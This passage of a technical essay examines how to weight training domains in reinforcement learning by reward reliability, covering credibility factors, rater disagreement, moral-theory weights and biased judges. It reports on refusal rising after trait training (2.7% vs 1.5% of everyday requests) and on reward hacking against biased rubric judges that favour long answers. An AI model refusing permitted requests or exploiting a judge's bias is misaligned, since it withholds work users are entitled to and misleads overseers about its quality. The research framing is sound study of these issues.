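weight of domain d = v_d Z_d / Σⱼ vⱼ Zⱼ

In this example, the Z's are invented and the three value weights are equal. The last two columns show the effect of having the ethics judge score each answer 20 times instead of 5:

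| Domain | Z | Share | Z with 20 ethics judgments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.95 | 51% | 0.95 | 44% |
| Medical advice | 0.60 | 32% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.30 | 16% | 0.63 | 29% |

A Z of 0.30 with five judgments means that k is 11.7, so 20 judgments raise Z to 20/31.7, or 0.63. Quadrupling the number of judge calls therefore increases ethics' influence by 13 percentage points. Medicine's influence falls by four points, although its own reward is unchanged.

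A domain with a less reliable reward can still get a larger share of the training weight if developers value it more. If they care three times as much about ethics as about the other domains, ethics gets 37% with five judgments, against 39% for mathematics and 24% for medicine. They have to choose these value weights as if every reward were perfect, because lowering the weight for ethics out of distrust of the judge would discount the domain twice.

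The shares describe the intended average update, assuming that the domains' noise-free updates are equally large. Under GRPO they therefore require multipliers of √Z:

| Multiplier on GRPO's advantages | Mathematics | Medical advice | Ethical dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| √Z | 51% | 32% | 16% |
| Z | 60% | 30% | 11% |

Answer lengths would still distort these figures if the loss is averaged over tokens. A developer could correct for that by using the shares as targets in Su and colleagues' domain contribution reweighting.

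### Averaging already removes random noise

A critic of the rule can point out that training averages over thousands of answers, so random errors cancel without any discount. The formula for γ supports this. Suppose the noise variance from a single prompt is nine times the squared signal. With one prompt, the best multiplier is 0.10. Averaging over 64 independent prompts divides the noise variance by 64 and raises the multiplier to 0.88, and with 1,024 prompts it reaches 0.99. The Z of the individual scores stays at 0.30 throughout, so using it as a weight with large batches would discount the domain far too much. Plesner and colleagues likewise conclude that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards.

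The best reply is that compute is limited. Noise slows learning, and a run may end before the errors have averaged out. If the developer applies the weight through sampling, a discount moves compute to domains where the model learns more from each answer. But this argument is about the speed of learning, and it gets weaker as batches grow and runs get longer.

It's also an argument for better measurement. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates mobile phones. Its developers replaced a single overall verdict with a list of separate checks and had the judge score each attempt five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%. The report attributes the gain to measuring the same objective more accurately, but part of it may come from a change in the rules, which used to pass an attempt that met any one condition and now require all of them. The old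 judge probably passed many failed attempts consistently, and averaging its scores would not have removed those errors.

### Discounting changes the goal

Suppose a change to the model would raise the expected mathematics reward by 0.1 and lower the ethics reward by 0.2. With equal weights, the objective falls by 0.033, so training would discourage the change. With weights of 51% for mathematics and 16% for ethics, the objective rises by 0.019, so training would encourage it. A longer record raises Z in insurance, but more training steps don't raise it here, so a domain that is hard to score stays discounted for the whole run, even if the developers care about it most.

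The usual weights also distort the goal, but that is a poor reason to adopt a rule whose added distortion falls mainly on domains like ethics. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with the plain gradient of the expected reward. With 16 answers per prompt, GRPO multiplies that gradient by about 3.16 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and by 1.87 for one it solves half the time. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can instead let tasks whose rewards vary more within a prompt dominate, as *GoLongRL* (2026) points out.

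A floor on the weight for ethics is a better answer. If ethics must have at least 25% of the weight, mathematics and medicine divide the other 75% in proportion to their Z's and get 46% and 29%. The change in the example then lowers the objective by 0.004, so training would again discourage it, but only slightly. The gate in *RAR²* is a precedent on a smaller scale, since it lets developers protect a criterion whatever its reliability. However, a floor also guarantees that the model keeps learning from the judge, including the judge's mistakes.

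Ramesh and colleagues go further and raise the weight of any task whose average reward is below the weighted average of all tasks. They use average rewards because GRPO's loss can be the same for a task the model always fails and one it always solves. In the strictest version of their objective, all the weight goes to the task with the lowest reward. This protects neglected domains, but it doesn't account for reliability, so an ethics domain whose judge scores harshly and at random would get more weight. A developer could use the method to adjust the value weights and leave reliability to Z, but rewards would still need comparable scales, so that a low score means the same thing in every domain.

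### Why sampling theory gives noisy groups more effort

Statisticians who plan surveys seem to do the opposite of what the rule recommends. Suppose a survey covers several groups, and the goal is to estimate the overall average with B observations. Group j makes up a share πⱼ of the population, and its members' answers have a standard deviation of Sⱼ. With nⱼ observations from each group, the variance of the estimate is

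Σⱼ πⱼ² Sⱼ² / nⱼ

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the standard derivation. When the variance is at its minimum, moving one observation from any group to another must leave it unchanged, so πⱼ² Sⱼ² / nⱼ² must be the same for every group. Therefore nⱼ is proportional to πⱼ Sⱼ. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives noisier groups more observations. If three equally large groups have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, they get 17%, 33% and 50% of the sample, and the variance is 14% lower than with an equal split.

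When observations differ in cost, the best number to take from group j is proportional to πⱼ Sⱼ / √cⱼ, where cⱼ is the cost of one observation, according to *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026). If an observation from the noisiest group costs four times as much as one from any other group, the noisiest group gets only a third of the observations but still uses two thirds of the budget.

Neyman allocation is compatible with the credibility rule because the two apply at different stages. Neyman allocation determines how many observations to collect from each group, and every group keeps its weight πⱼ in the final average however noisy it is. The credibility rule determines how far to trust the data after collection. A developer can do both by first using more judge calls on ethics and then discounting for the remaining noise. In the example with 20 judgments per answer, the extra calls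 nearly doubled the share that the credibility rule gives to ethics. The objection does show that a discount should not be the first response to a noisy judge.

Effort can also mean more answers per prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict how often the model will solve each prompt and give more answers to those with less certain results. For RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others, the best number of answers n follows

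n − 1 ∝ √(p(1 − p))

where p is the predicted success rate. A prompt with a p of 0.5 therefore gets five extra answers for every three that a prompt with a p of 0.1 gets. A lower limit of at least three answers works as a floor, because a smaller group is unlikely to contain both successes and failures.

They compared their method with an equal split and with an inverse-variance rule, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of eight answers per prompt:

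| Allocation | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Inverse variance | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' method | 9.7% | 6.4% |

On a 7-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and budget, the gain over an equal split was two points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025. The variance comes from the model's own successes and failures, scored by rule-based checkers, so it is mostly signal. The result supports putting effort where outcomes vary, but it doesn't show how to handle a judge that scores inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues leave noisy rewards to future work.

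### Domains are not draws from one population

Bühlmann's formula assumes that the groups come from one population. Mathematics, medicine and ethics don't, but this doesn't affect the Z in this rule, because it compares answers within one domain.

The objection has more force against the complement. Shrinking the ethics gradient toward an average that includes mathematics makes sense only if the two domains call for similar changes. Actuaries sort dissimilar groups into classes, and a developer could do the same with domains. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) suggests one way to define the classes. For free-form answers in mathematics, logic and science, it trains reward models that judge whether an answer means the same as a reference solution. For search, it trains a model of preferences between answers. Under such a scheme, mathematics and science could plausibly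 share a complement. Medicine and ethics might not, even though both rely on a judge, because a judge that is good at assessing dosage advice may be bad at weighing a promise against a harm.

### The closest existing systems

No published reinforcement learning system appears to weight whole domains by the reliability of their rewards. The nearest match comes from supervised learning. *LogSigma at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a model that predicts how positive and how intense the emotion in a text is. During training, the model learns a noise variance σ² for each of these two tasks and multiplies the task's loss by 1/σ², so intensity, the noisier task, counts for less.

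This works because every prediction has a label, so σ² can be estimated from the typical size of the error. In reinforcement learning, a low reward may mean only that the answer was bad, so measuring the noise requires scoring the same answer again.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for specialised professional work, uses almost exactly the measure that the rule needs. It assesses judges partly by "discriminative reliability", the extent to which stable differences between answers to the same prompt stand out from the judge's own variability, and it assesses agreement with experts separately. It uses both measures to design the rewards, a stage that comes before weighting the domains.

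Other systems apply similar weights to single answers or pairs of answers. In an example from Pan, Yang and colleagues' *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), a reward model scores a wordy, repetitive answer at 20 and a helpful one at 8, in a group of four that averages 9. GRPO then gives the bad answer an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15. Their reward model predicts a range along with each score, and answers with wide ranges get less influence. *Range-GRPO* (2026) weights each pair of answers by λ/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ), where hᵢ and hⱼ measure the uncertainty of the two scores and λ is a constant. This weight has the form of a credibility factor. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has several judges apply the same rubric and uses their disagreement as part of the training signal.

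The signal-to-noise ratio in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, sounds like the one in the gradient formula but measures something else. GD²PO trains on several rewards for the same answer, such as correctness and length, and calculates

ratio = |Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ| / Σᵢ |wᵢAᵢ|

where Aᵢ is the answer's advantage on reward i and wᵢ is that reward's weight. If an answer has advantages of 1.2 for correctness and −0.8 for length, with equal weights, the ratio is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. GD²PO drops answers whose ratio is below a threshold, such as 0.5. It then multiplies the prompt's update by the fraction of answers it kept. Because the dropped answers already contribute nothing, a prompt that keeps half its answers ends up with about a quarter of its influence.

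The ratio measures conflict between rewards rather than their reliability. Two judges who toss coins and happen to agree would give a ratio of 1, while two perfectly reliable judges of helpfulness and harmlessness may often disagree. In the experiments, conflict between those two goals persisted throughout training. Weighting domains by this ratio would give ethics less weight because it contains real trade-offs. The evidence for the prompt weights is also weak. On one tool-use test, they raised accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9% with one version of the filter and from 62.2% to 62.8% with another. Both gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the full method, which was about two points.

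*ENCORE*, by contrast, does try to measure reliability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules. They then calculated the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every rating is the same and largest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with high entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 on one data set and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore weights each rule in proportion to

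e^(−H/2)

On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, this weighting scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five subtests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another base model, the overall gain was 5.4 points.

Entropy would not work as a measure of reliability for whole domains. A perfect mathematics checker that passes half the answers has the same entropy, 0.69, as a judge that passes or fails answers at random, so both would get the same weight. A checker that rejects every answer has zero entropy and would get the largest weight. Scores on a five-point scale can also have higher entropy than pass-or-fail verdicts, however good the judge is. ENCORE avoids much of this problem because all ten rules share one judge and one set of answers.

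*AWPO* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets spread in the opposite way. It trains tool-using models on a rule-based reward plus a judge's score for the reasoning. It gives the combined reward more weight when its scores vary more relative to the rule-based reward, up to a cap that guards against judge errors. Its justification is that an upper limit on how much one training step can improve the model rises with the variance. The usual definition of smoothness, which the paper relies on, also implies a lower limit that falls as the gradient gets noisier.

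ENCORE therefore treats varied scores as a sign of noise, while AWPO treats them as a sign of information. Either can be right, but a developer with only one score per answer can't tell which.

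## Subjective and ethical domains

Scoring the same answer twice shows whether a judge model is consistent. With human raters this check isn't enough, because two people can each be consistent and still disagree. Before giving a domain less weight because its scores vary, a developer has to work out how much of the variation is error rather than disagreement between raters.

### When disagreement is error

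A rater who gives the same answer 60 on Monday and 75 on Friday is inconsistent, and averaging repeated scores reduces this error. A strict rater may give 40 where a generous one gives 80, even though both rank the answers in the same order. A developer who knows how each rater uses the scale can correct for this difference. But two raters may also rank the same answers in opposite orders every time because one puts honesty first and the other puts kindness first, and collecting more scores from them would not resolve the disagreement.

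Suppose five people score two answers to a question about whether to tell a dying relative a painful truth. Answer A advises telling the truth and answer B advises keeping quiet. Each invented score below is one person's average over many repeats, and that person's single scores have a variance of 24 around it.

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Preference for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | +20 |
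| 2 | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| Average | 66 | 58 | +8 |

If these five are the whole population of raters, a single score from a randomly chosen rater has a variance of 400, which comes from four sources:

| Source | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The difference between the answers' averages | 16 | 4% |
| How generously each person scores | 216 | 54% |
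| Which answer each person prefers | 144 | 36% |
| Inconsistency | 24 | 6% |

The same ratings give different values of Z depending on how a developer treats them. Treating everything except the first row as noise gives 0.04. Correcting for generosity raises Z to 16/184, or 0.09, and counting each person's own preference as real raises it to 160/184, or 0.87.

The right figure depends on what the model has to do. If it must give everyone the same answer, it can learn only the average preference, and differences in values make that average harder to estimate. The right figure is then 0.09 for one score, or 0.66 if 20 randomly chosen people score each answer. If the model can adapt to the person asking, the differences in values are part of what it should learn.

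Pooling can also erase a minority view. Suppose the developer wants to estimate rater 5's own preference and shrinks it toward the average with the pooled Z:

0.04 × (−40) + 0.96 × 8 = 6.1

Rater 5's strong preference for B has become a mild preference for A. The correct Z for this purpose uses the variance in preferences between people (576) and the variance of the noise in one measured preference (48). This gives a Z of 0.92 and an estimate of −36.

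Averaging the scores has a similar effect. A averages 66 and B averages 58, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if all five people had preferred A. Dr. GRPO would reflect the disagreement by giving advantages of 4 and −4, instead of the 10 and −10 it would give if the five were unanimous. Giving the domain less weight would weaken the push toward A, but it would never push the model toward B.

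### Fitting each rater's scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for differences in how people use a scale. The method starts from one reward model trained on everyone's preferences and predicts rater j's score for an answer as

αⱼ × r + βⱼ

where r is the reward model's score. The offset βⱼ reflects how generous the rater is, and the slope αⱼ reflects how far apart the rater puts good and bad answers. PEBS estimates both in four steps:

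1. Fit a slope and an offset to each rater's past scores by least squares.
2. Calculate the sampling variance V of each slope. It is σ²/(n × s²), where σ² is the variance of the prediction errors, n is the rater's number of scores and s² is the variance of r over the answers the rater saw.
3. Estimate the between-variance τ² of the slopes by the usual subtraction, setting a negative result to zero.
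4. Give the rater's own slope a weight of τ²/(τ² + V) and the population's average slope the rest. Do the same for the offset.

This is Bühlmann's formula with raters as the groups. Raj tested it on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The test covered 1,394 raters who had each given at least six scores.

| Scale used for predictions | Typical error, in points |
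| --- | --- |
| None fitted | 27.13 |
| One scale for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate scale for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate scales, then shrinkage | 23.33 |

The full method's error is 8.58% lower than with one scale for everybody. Separate scales achieve 7.02% without any shrinkage, so shrinkage adds fairly little for the average rater in this data. It matters more when scores are few. Separate scales need about 20 scores per rater to match the common scale, while PEBS does better from five onward. (With about three scores, PEBS does worse than the common scale.)

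Most of the gain comes from shrinking the offsets, which alone lowers the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes lowers it by 0.74%. The offset gain persists even if Raj shuffles the reward model's scores, so it comes from knowing how generously people rate and has nothing to do with the answers.

The gain was somewhat smaller on harder tests. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.88% on held-out conversations, where a competing method that groups users by learned prototypes achieved 8.13%. PEBS also lowered the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, which is closer to ethics than general chat is because 100 people rated how harmful answers were. But the gain was only 0.5% on a data set with five-point ratings, a scale about as short as those in many rubrics. A formula that had forecast the gain accurately elsewhere predicted 18% for that data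 set.

With PEBS, the reward model still picked the answer a person preferred 68.34% of the time, because multiplying scores by a positive slope and adding an offset can't change their order. PEBS also can't represent rater 5 in the example above. If the reward model scores A above B, the predicted scores for every rater with a positive slope will have the same order. The method corrects for how generously each rater scores, but differences in raters' values remain in the prediction error.

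Correcting scores with the fitted scales would also have no effect on GRPO if one rater's scale applied to a whole group of answers, because the normalization cancels the offset and slope. The correction could still help when different people score different answers in a group, by putting their scores on a common scale.

Calibration may matter for algorithms that use the size of the scores. Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PRISM with proximal policy optimization. With the uncorrected reward, training collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point. With the PEBS reward, training did not collapse, and a judge scored the resulting model 2.16 points higher. Raj gives few details of this experiment, so it is weak evidence that calibration improves a trained model.

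The method failed badly in one set of experiments. HelpSteer2 is a data set that rates answers on five qualities, including coherence and verbosity, but doesn't identify its raters. Raj therefore treated the five qualities as if they were five raters, and trained reward models only on coherence:

| Base model | Effect of PEBS on the error for coherence |
| --- | --- |
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% lower |
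| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% lower, but inconclusive |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 110% higher |
| Llama-3-8B | 171% higher |

In both failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to everything. The base models were probably not the cause, because training the same four on verbosity instead reduced the coherence error by 42% to 43% on all of them. Raj doesn't claim to know the cause. A developer can easily check the spread of a reward model's scores before fitting anyone's scale to them.

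Shrinkage can also make predictions worse for some raters, as PEBS did for 28.1% of those in PRISM. It pulls raters with few scores furthest toward the average, so if those raters come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the errors will be largest for those groups. Raj recommends checking for this. Sorting raters into demographic classes would not solve the problem, because age, region, education, politics and fluency in English had no detectable relation to how people used the scale, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

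### Estimating people's interests and combining them

A judge that scores one answer on behalf of several people has to estimate how well the answer serves each of them and decide how much each person counts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, separate the errors in these two tasks. They write the judge's score as

Σᵢ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ)

plus some leftover noise. Here uᵢ is how satisfied person i really is and wᵢ is the weight that person should get. δᵢ is the judge's error about the person's satisfaction, and ηᵢ is the amount by which the judge's weight is off.

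Errors in the judge's weights change the score only if the answer satisfies people unequally. Suppose two travellers have satisfactions of 0.9 and 0.3, and the judge's weights move from equal to 0.6 and 0.4. The score rises from 0.60 to 0.66, although the plan has not changed. If both satisfactions were 0.6, the score would stay the same. Conflicts between travellers therefore make a plan's score less stable, as well as making the plan harder to judge.

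Zheng and colleagues tested this on 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They rewrote each plan 55 times without changing its content, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order, and had three judges score the versions from 1 to 10. For plans of medium and high quality, the variance between versions was 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight.

One of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, so rescoring the same text would have made it look perfectly reliable. But changing only the order of the travellers moved one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. A developer who estimates Z for a judge like this should rescore reworded answers as well as identical ones.

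Having the judge score each traveller separately helped with large groups. These are Gemini-3-Flash's variances for the better plans:

| How the judge scored | Two travellers | Eight travellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overall verdict | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Each traveller separately, with weights the judge chose each time | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Each traveller separately, with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

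With eight travellers, separate scoring accounts for about 70% of the total reduction, and fixed weights account for the rest. Unstable weights are therefore the smaller problem in this table, although the paper emphasizes them. With two travellers, separate scoring made the scores less stable.

Their method, DECOMPR, fixes the weights before the judge sees any plan. It gives each traveller a difficulty score dᵢ that rises with the number and strictness of their requirements and with their conflicts with the other travellers. The weights are proportional to e^(dᵢ/τ), where τ controls how unequal they are. In an example from the paper, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3, and τ is 2, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 for these travellers gets an overall score of 0.55. Equal weights would give it 0.72, making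 it harder to see how badly the plan serves the first traveller.

Zheng and colleagues then used four reward methods to train a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 6,000 travel requests, and tested the results on 650 others:

| Reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall verdict | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
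| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

All four rewards made plans more useful on average, but only DECOMPR also made them fairer. It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights, because DECOMPR also checks facts with tools and scores each traveller separately, and no run combined those features with equal weights.

Favouring the person who is hardest to please is a moral position too. Someone else might give everyone the same weight, or favour whoever has most at stake. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may not be the only correct ones. Fixing the weights in advance keeps the choice stable and lets others inspect it, which is an improvement over a judge that makes a new choice for every plan.

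### What ethics lacks

Ethical dilemmas usually have nothing a program can check, unlike travel plans, which have budgets and timetables. Several of the tools for handling noisy rewards therefore don't work on them. For instance, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction for a checker's error rates needs answers that are known to be right or wrong. Good examples are also scarce because people with relevant training have to write them.

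Choosing the complement, the value to shrink toward, is harder. An insurer who shrinks a small group's record toward the wrong average will find out when next year's claims arrive, but in ethics no later observation shows which complement was right. Each candidate also favours somebody's values. Shrinking toward the average rater favours the majority, shrinking toward a shared judge favours whatever moral views its training produced, and making no update favours the views already in the model from pretraining.

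It is unclear what kind of quantity a moral reward should be. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) points out that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong don't. An average of 0.7 can describe how good an answer is. But if seven raters call an act permissible and three call it forbidden, 0.7 is the share of raters who would permit the act, not the degree to which it is permissible. Averaging and shrinkage therefore work well for judgments of better and worse, but poorly for prohibitions.

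Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish doing the right thing from responding to a situation appropriately. Someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying does both, while someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does only the first. A reward that scores only the final choice gives both donors the same score, which is a reason to have a judge read the model's reasoning as well.

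### Weights on moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty give each ethical theory a credence between 0 and 1, with the credences adding up to 1. One common rule scores an action by multiplying each theory's verdict by that theory's credence and adding up the results. In Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2025), a credence stands for the share of people who endorse the theory. This credence is closer to a value weight than to a measure of reliability, since a theory can be popular and still hard to apply.

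Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should depend on the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. Under a duty-based theory, it should save the person in immediate danger. A utilitarian theory may favour the insulin, but only if the blockade lasts, and the robot lacks both the time and the computing power to predict this reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence for saving the insulin by 0.1.

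Suppose, with invented scores, that the utilitarian theory gives the insulin 10 and the patient 2, while the duty-based theory gives them 0 and 6. With equal credences, the insulin averages 5 and the patient 4, so the robot chooses the insulin. If the robot applies the factor of 0.1 to the utilitarian theory's credence for the insulin and rescales the credences for that action to add up to 1, the utilitarian theory's weight falls to 9%. The insulin's score drops to 0.9, below the patient's 4, and the robot saves the patient.

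This resembles multiplying a value weight by a reliability, as in the rule for whole domains. But because the credences now differ between actions, the combined score can be higher for an action that both theories rank lower. For example, if the utilitarian theory scores actions X and Y at 10 and 9, and the duty-based theory scores them at 2 and 1, both theories rank X higher. If the factor of 0.1 applies only to X, however, X gets a combined score of 2.7 and Y gets 5.

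Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can behave this way. They see it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined, and don't consider it a reason to ignore context. In a training reward, this behavior would be risky because the policy could learn to write answers that rank lower on every criterion. A developer can avoid this by fixing the weights for each prompt, as Zheng and colleagues do, and applying them to all the answers in the group.

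The theories' scales also need to be comparable. Szabo and Modgil note that a theory with an absolute prohibition on torture might give it a negative score ten times larger than a consequentialist theory would. Even a small credence in that theory could then decide the outcome. Raters who use different scales create the same problem, but moral theories have no past scores from which to estimate a slope.

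### Training on a judge of moral reasoning

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) trained three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. In one version, the reward was the game's payoff plus half of a score from 0 to 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to the model's reasoning. The judge considered the quality of the reasoning, whether it supported the chosen move, whether the model was just playing to the rubric, and whether the reasoning was consistent with duty-based ethics, so the reward favored one moral theory.

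Singh assessed the judge's signal by how much its scores varied during training, and didn't compare the scores with human moral judgments. The scores' standard deviation was 0.01 for a 2-billion-parameter model from earlier work, 0.04 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.05 for Gemma-2-27B. Rewarding the reasoning worked less well than rewarding moral actions on the two smaller models, and about equally well on the largest. Singh suggests that the smallest model couldn't learn from the judge because the judge gave nearly all its answers the same score.

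Low variance does show that a reward has little to teach, but high variance can be mere noise, as Singh's own control experiment demonstrates. The experiment replaced the judge's scores with random numbers, which vary far more than the judge's did. (Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29.) The test used 205 moral scenarios, with and without instructions that pressed the model to adopt an unscrupulous persona. The table shows how much less ethical the 27-billion-parameter model's choices became under that pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1:

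| Moral part of the training reward | Deterioration under pressure |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.175 |
| Random numbers | 0.168 |
| Moral actions | 0.045 |
| Judge's score for moral reasoning | 0.030 |

A quarter of the trained models' training games included similar personas. The same was true for the model trained with random rewards, which hardly improved, so exposure alone doesn't explain the result. The unvalidated judge's scores therefore carried some real information. Role-play as a named fictional character still weakened the trained models considerably.

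The same training also lowered the largest model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, from 78% to about 67%. The smaller models didn't lose accuracy in the comparable test. The drop is a serious warning because the reward was meant to improve this domain, and the variance of the judge's scores didn't reveal the drop. Singh suggests that the model may have partly learned to reproduce the judge's own moral judgments. Checking that would require human ratings.

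### Rewards for beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a moral reward in a realistic training mixture. They listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. For each trait, they had a language model generate difficult conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and education, along with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. They also trained a comparison model with the same compute on the standard data alone.

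The model trained with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that its training had not targeted, by 9.1 percentage points on average. After a correction for multiple testing, 30 of the improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Scores on science, coding and instruction-following tests did not fall.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations or the reward made the difference by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved on seven, so the improvement came from the reward.

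The benefit also spread to other domains. When the trait data came only from health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests for cheating on coding tasks and for deceptive reasoning. A domain weight based only on the reliability of the health reward would not account for these gains.

A drawback was that the model refused more often, turning down 2.7% of everyday requests (up from 1.5%) and 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations (up from 13.2%). Refusals don't explain the main result, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only prompts that both models had answered.

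Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* and published their data and code. After 100 steps of GRPO, GPT-OSS-20B improved on the traits in new domains, did better on general alignment benchmarks and resisted harmful personas better. Results were much weaker on other models, including one from the Nemotron 3.5 family. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

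The second explanation fits the credibility formula, since Z is lower for a model whose answers are nearly all good. A weight that works for one model may therefore be too high or too low for another, even with the same prompts and judge.

### Less weight or a guaranteed minimum

The case for giving ethical domains less weight is that their rewards are weak and, worse, hard to check. Developers who can't tell how good a reward is have reason to limit its effect on the model. The model learned nothing from Singh's random reward, so training with a judge that scores at random would use compute that could go to other domains. A judge with a moral bias is more dangerous because the model learns from it, and the lost accuracy on ETHICS may be an example.

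Supporters of a guaranteed minimum can answer that neglecting a domain also does harm, which Z doesn't measure. If a domain gets almost no weight because it is hard to score, the model may give dangerous advice there, even though nobody judged the domain unimportant. For example, a criterion against encouraging self-harm may have a low Z because nearly every answer already meets it. Dropping the criterion would remove the penalty for the rare answer that doesn't. *RAR²* allows for such cases by exempting from its reliability test the criteria that developers protect on normative grounds.

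Weak signals are still right more often than wrong if their errors are random. Zheng and colleagues give a formula for how often an answer one standard deviation better than its group's average gets an advantage with the correct sign. For an ethics judge with a Z of 0.30 and groups of 16 answers, the formula gives 75%.

The results from OpenAI suggest that a minimum would do little harm to other abilities, since 5% of the data was enough for broad gains with no measured loss elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried no other share, so their results don't show that 5% is the right amount. They also didn't report how consistent their judge was, so we can't use the result to decide whether a reward with a low Z should be protected. Nobody has yet trained the same model with an ethical domain at several different weights.

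A minimum also shouldn't make up for a Z that the developer has calculated badly. Suppose there are ten equally valued domains, nine of them with a Z of 0.90, and the five raters from the start of this section supply the scores for ethics. Weighting each domain by its Z would give ethics these shares:

| Treatment of the raters' disagreement | Z | Share for ethics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it is noise | 0.04 | 0.5% |
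| Corrected for generosity | 0.09 | 1.1% |
| Corrected, with 20 raters per answer | 0.66 | 7.5% |
| Each person's preference is real | 0.87 | 9.7% |

A 5% minimum would raise the share in the first two rows but not in the last two. Using the first row's Z, the developer might conclude that ethics needs an exception to the formula, when much of the problem is that some raters are stricter than others. Collecting more ratings would fix the rest if the model needs only the average view. If the model should also respect rater 5's view, the developer has to decide how it should answer people who disagree, which can't be done by changing the domain's weight.

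## Rewards that are stable but wrong

Suppose a medical judge gives extra credit to long answers, whether or not the extra text helps the patient. It will favour the same answers every time it scores them, so rescoring won't expose the mistake. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in measurement theory, random errors make repeated results inconsistent and so lower a measure's reliability, while systematic errors lower its validity. The credibility factor, Z, responds only to random errors, so a developer who weights domains by it can end up giving the most weight to the domain with the most biased reward.

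### How a repeated error raises Z

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Under GRPO, only bias that differs between answers to the same prompt does harm. Let T, E and N be the variances of the true reward, the bias and the noise within a prompt, and suppose the three parts are unrelated. T and E both recur at every rescoring, so the variance decomposition counts both as real differences between answers. With n scores per answer, this gives

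measured Z = (T + E) / (T + E + N/n)

The best multiplier for estimating the true reward counts only T as signal:

correct multiplier = T / (T + E + N/n)

In an example with invented variances, two domains each have a T of 1. The first has a biased judge, with an E of 3 and an N of 0.25. The second has an unbiased but noisier judge, with an E of 0 and an N of 1.

| Scores per answer | Biased judge: measured Z | Biased judge: correct multiplier | Unbiased judge: both figures |
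| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
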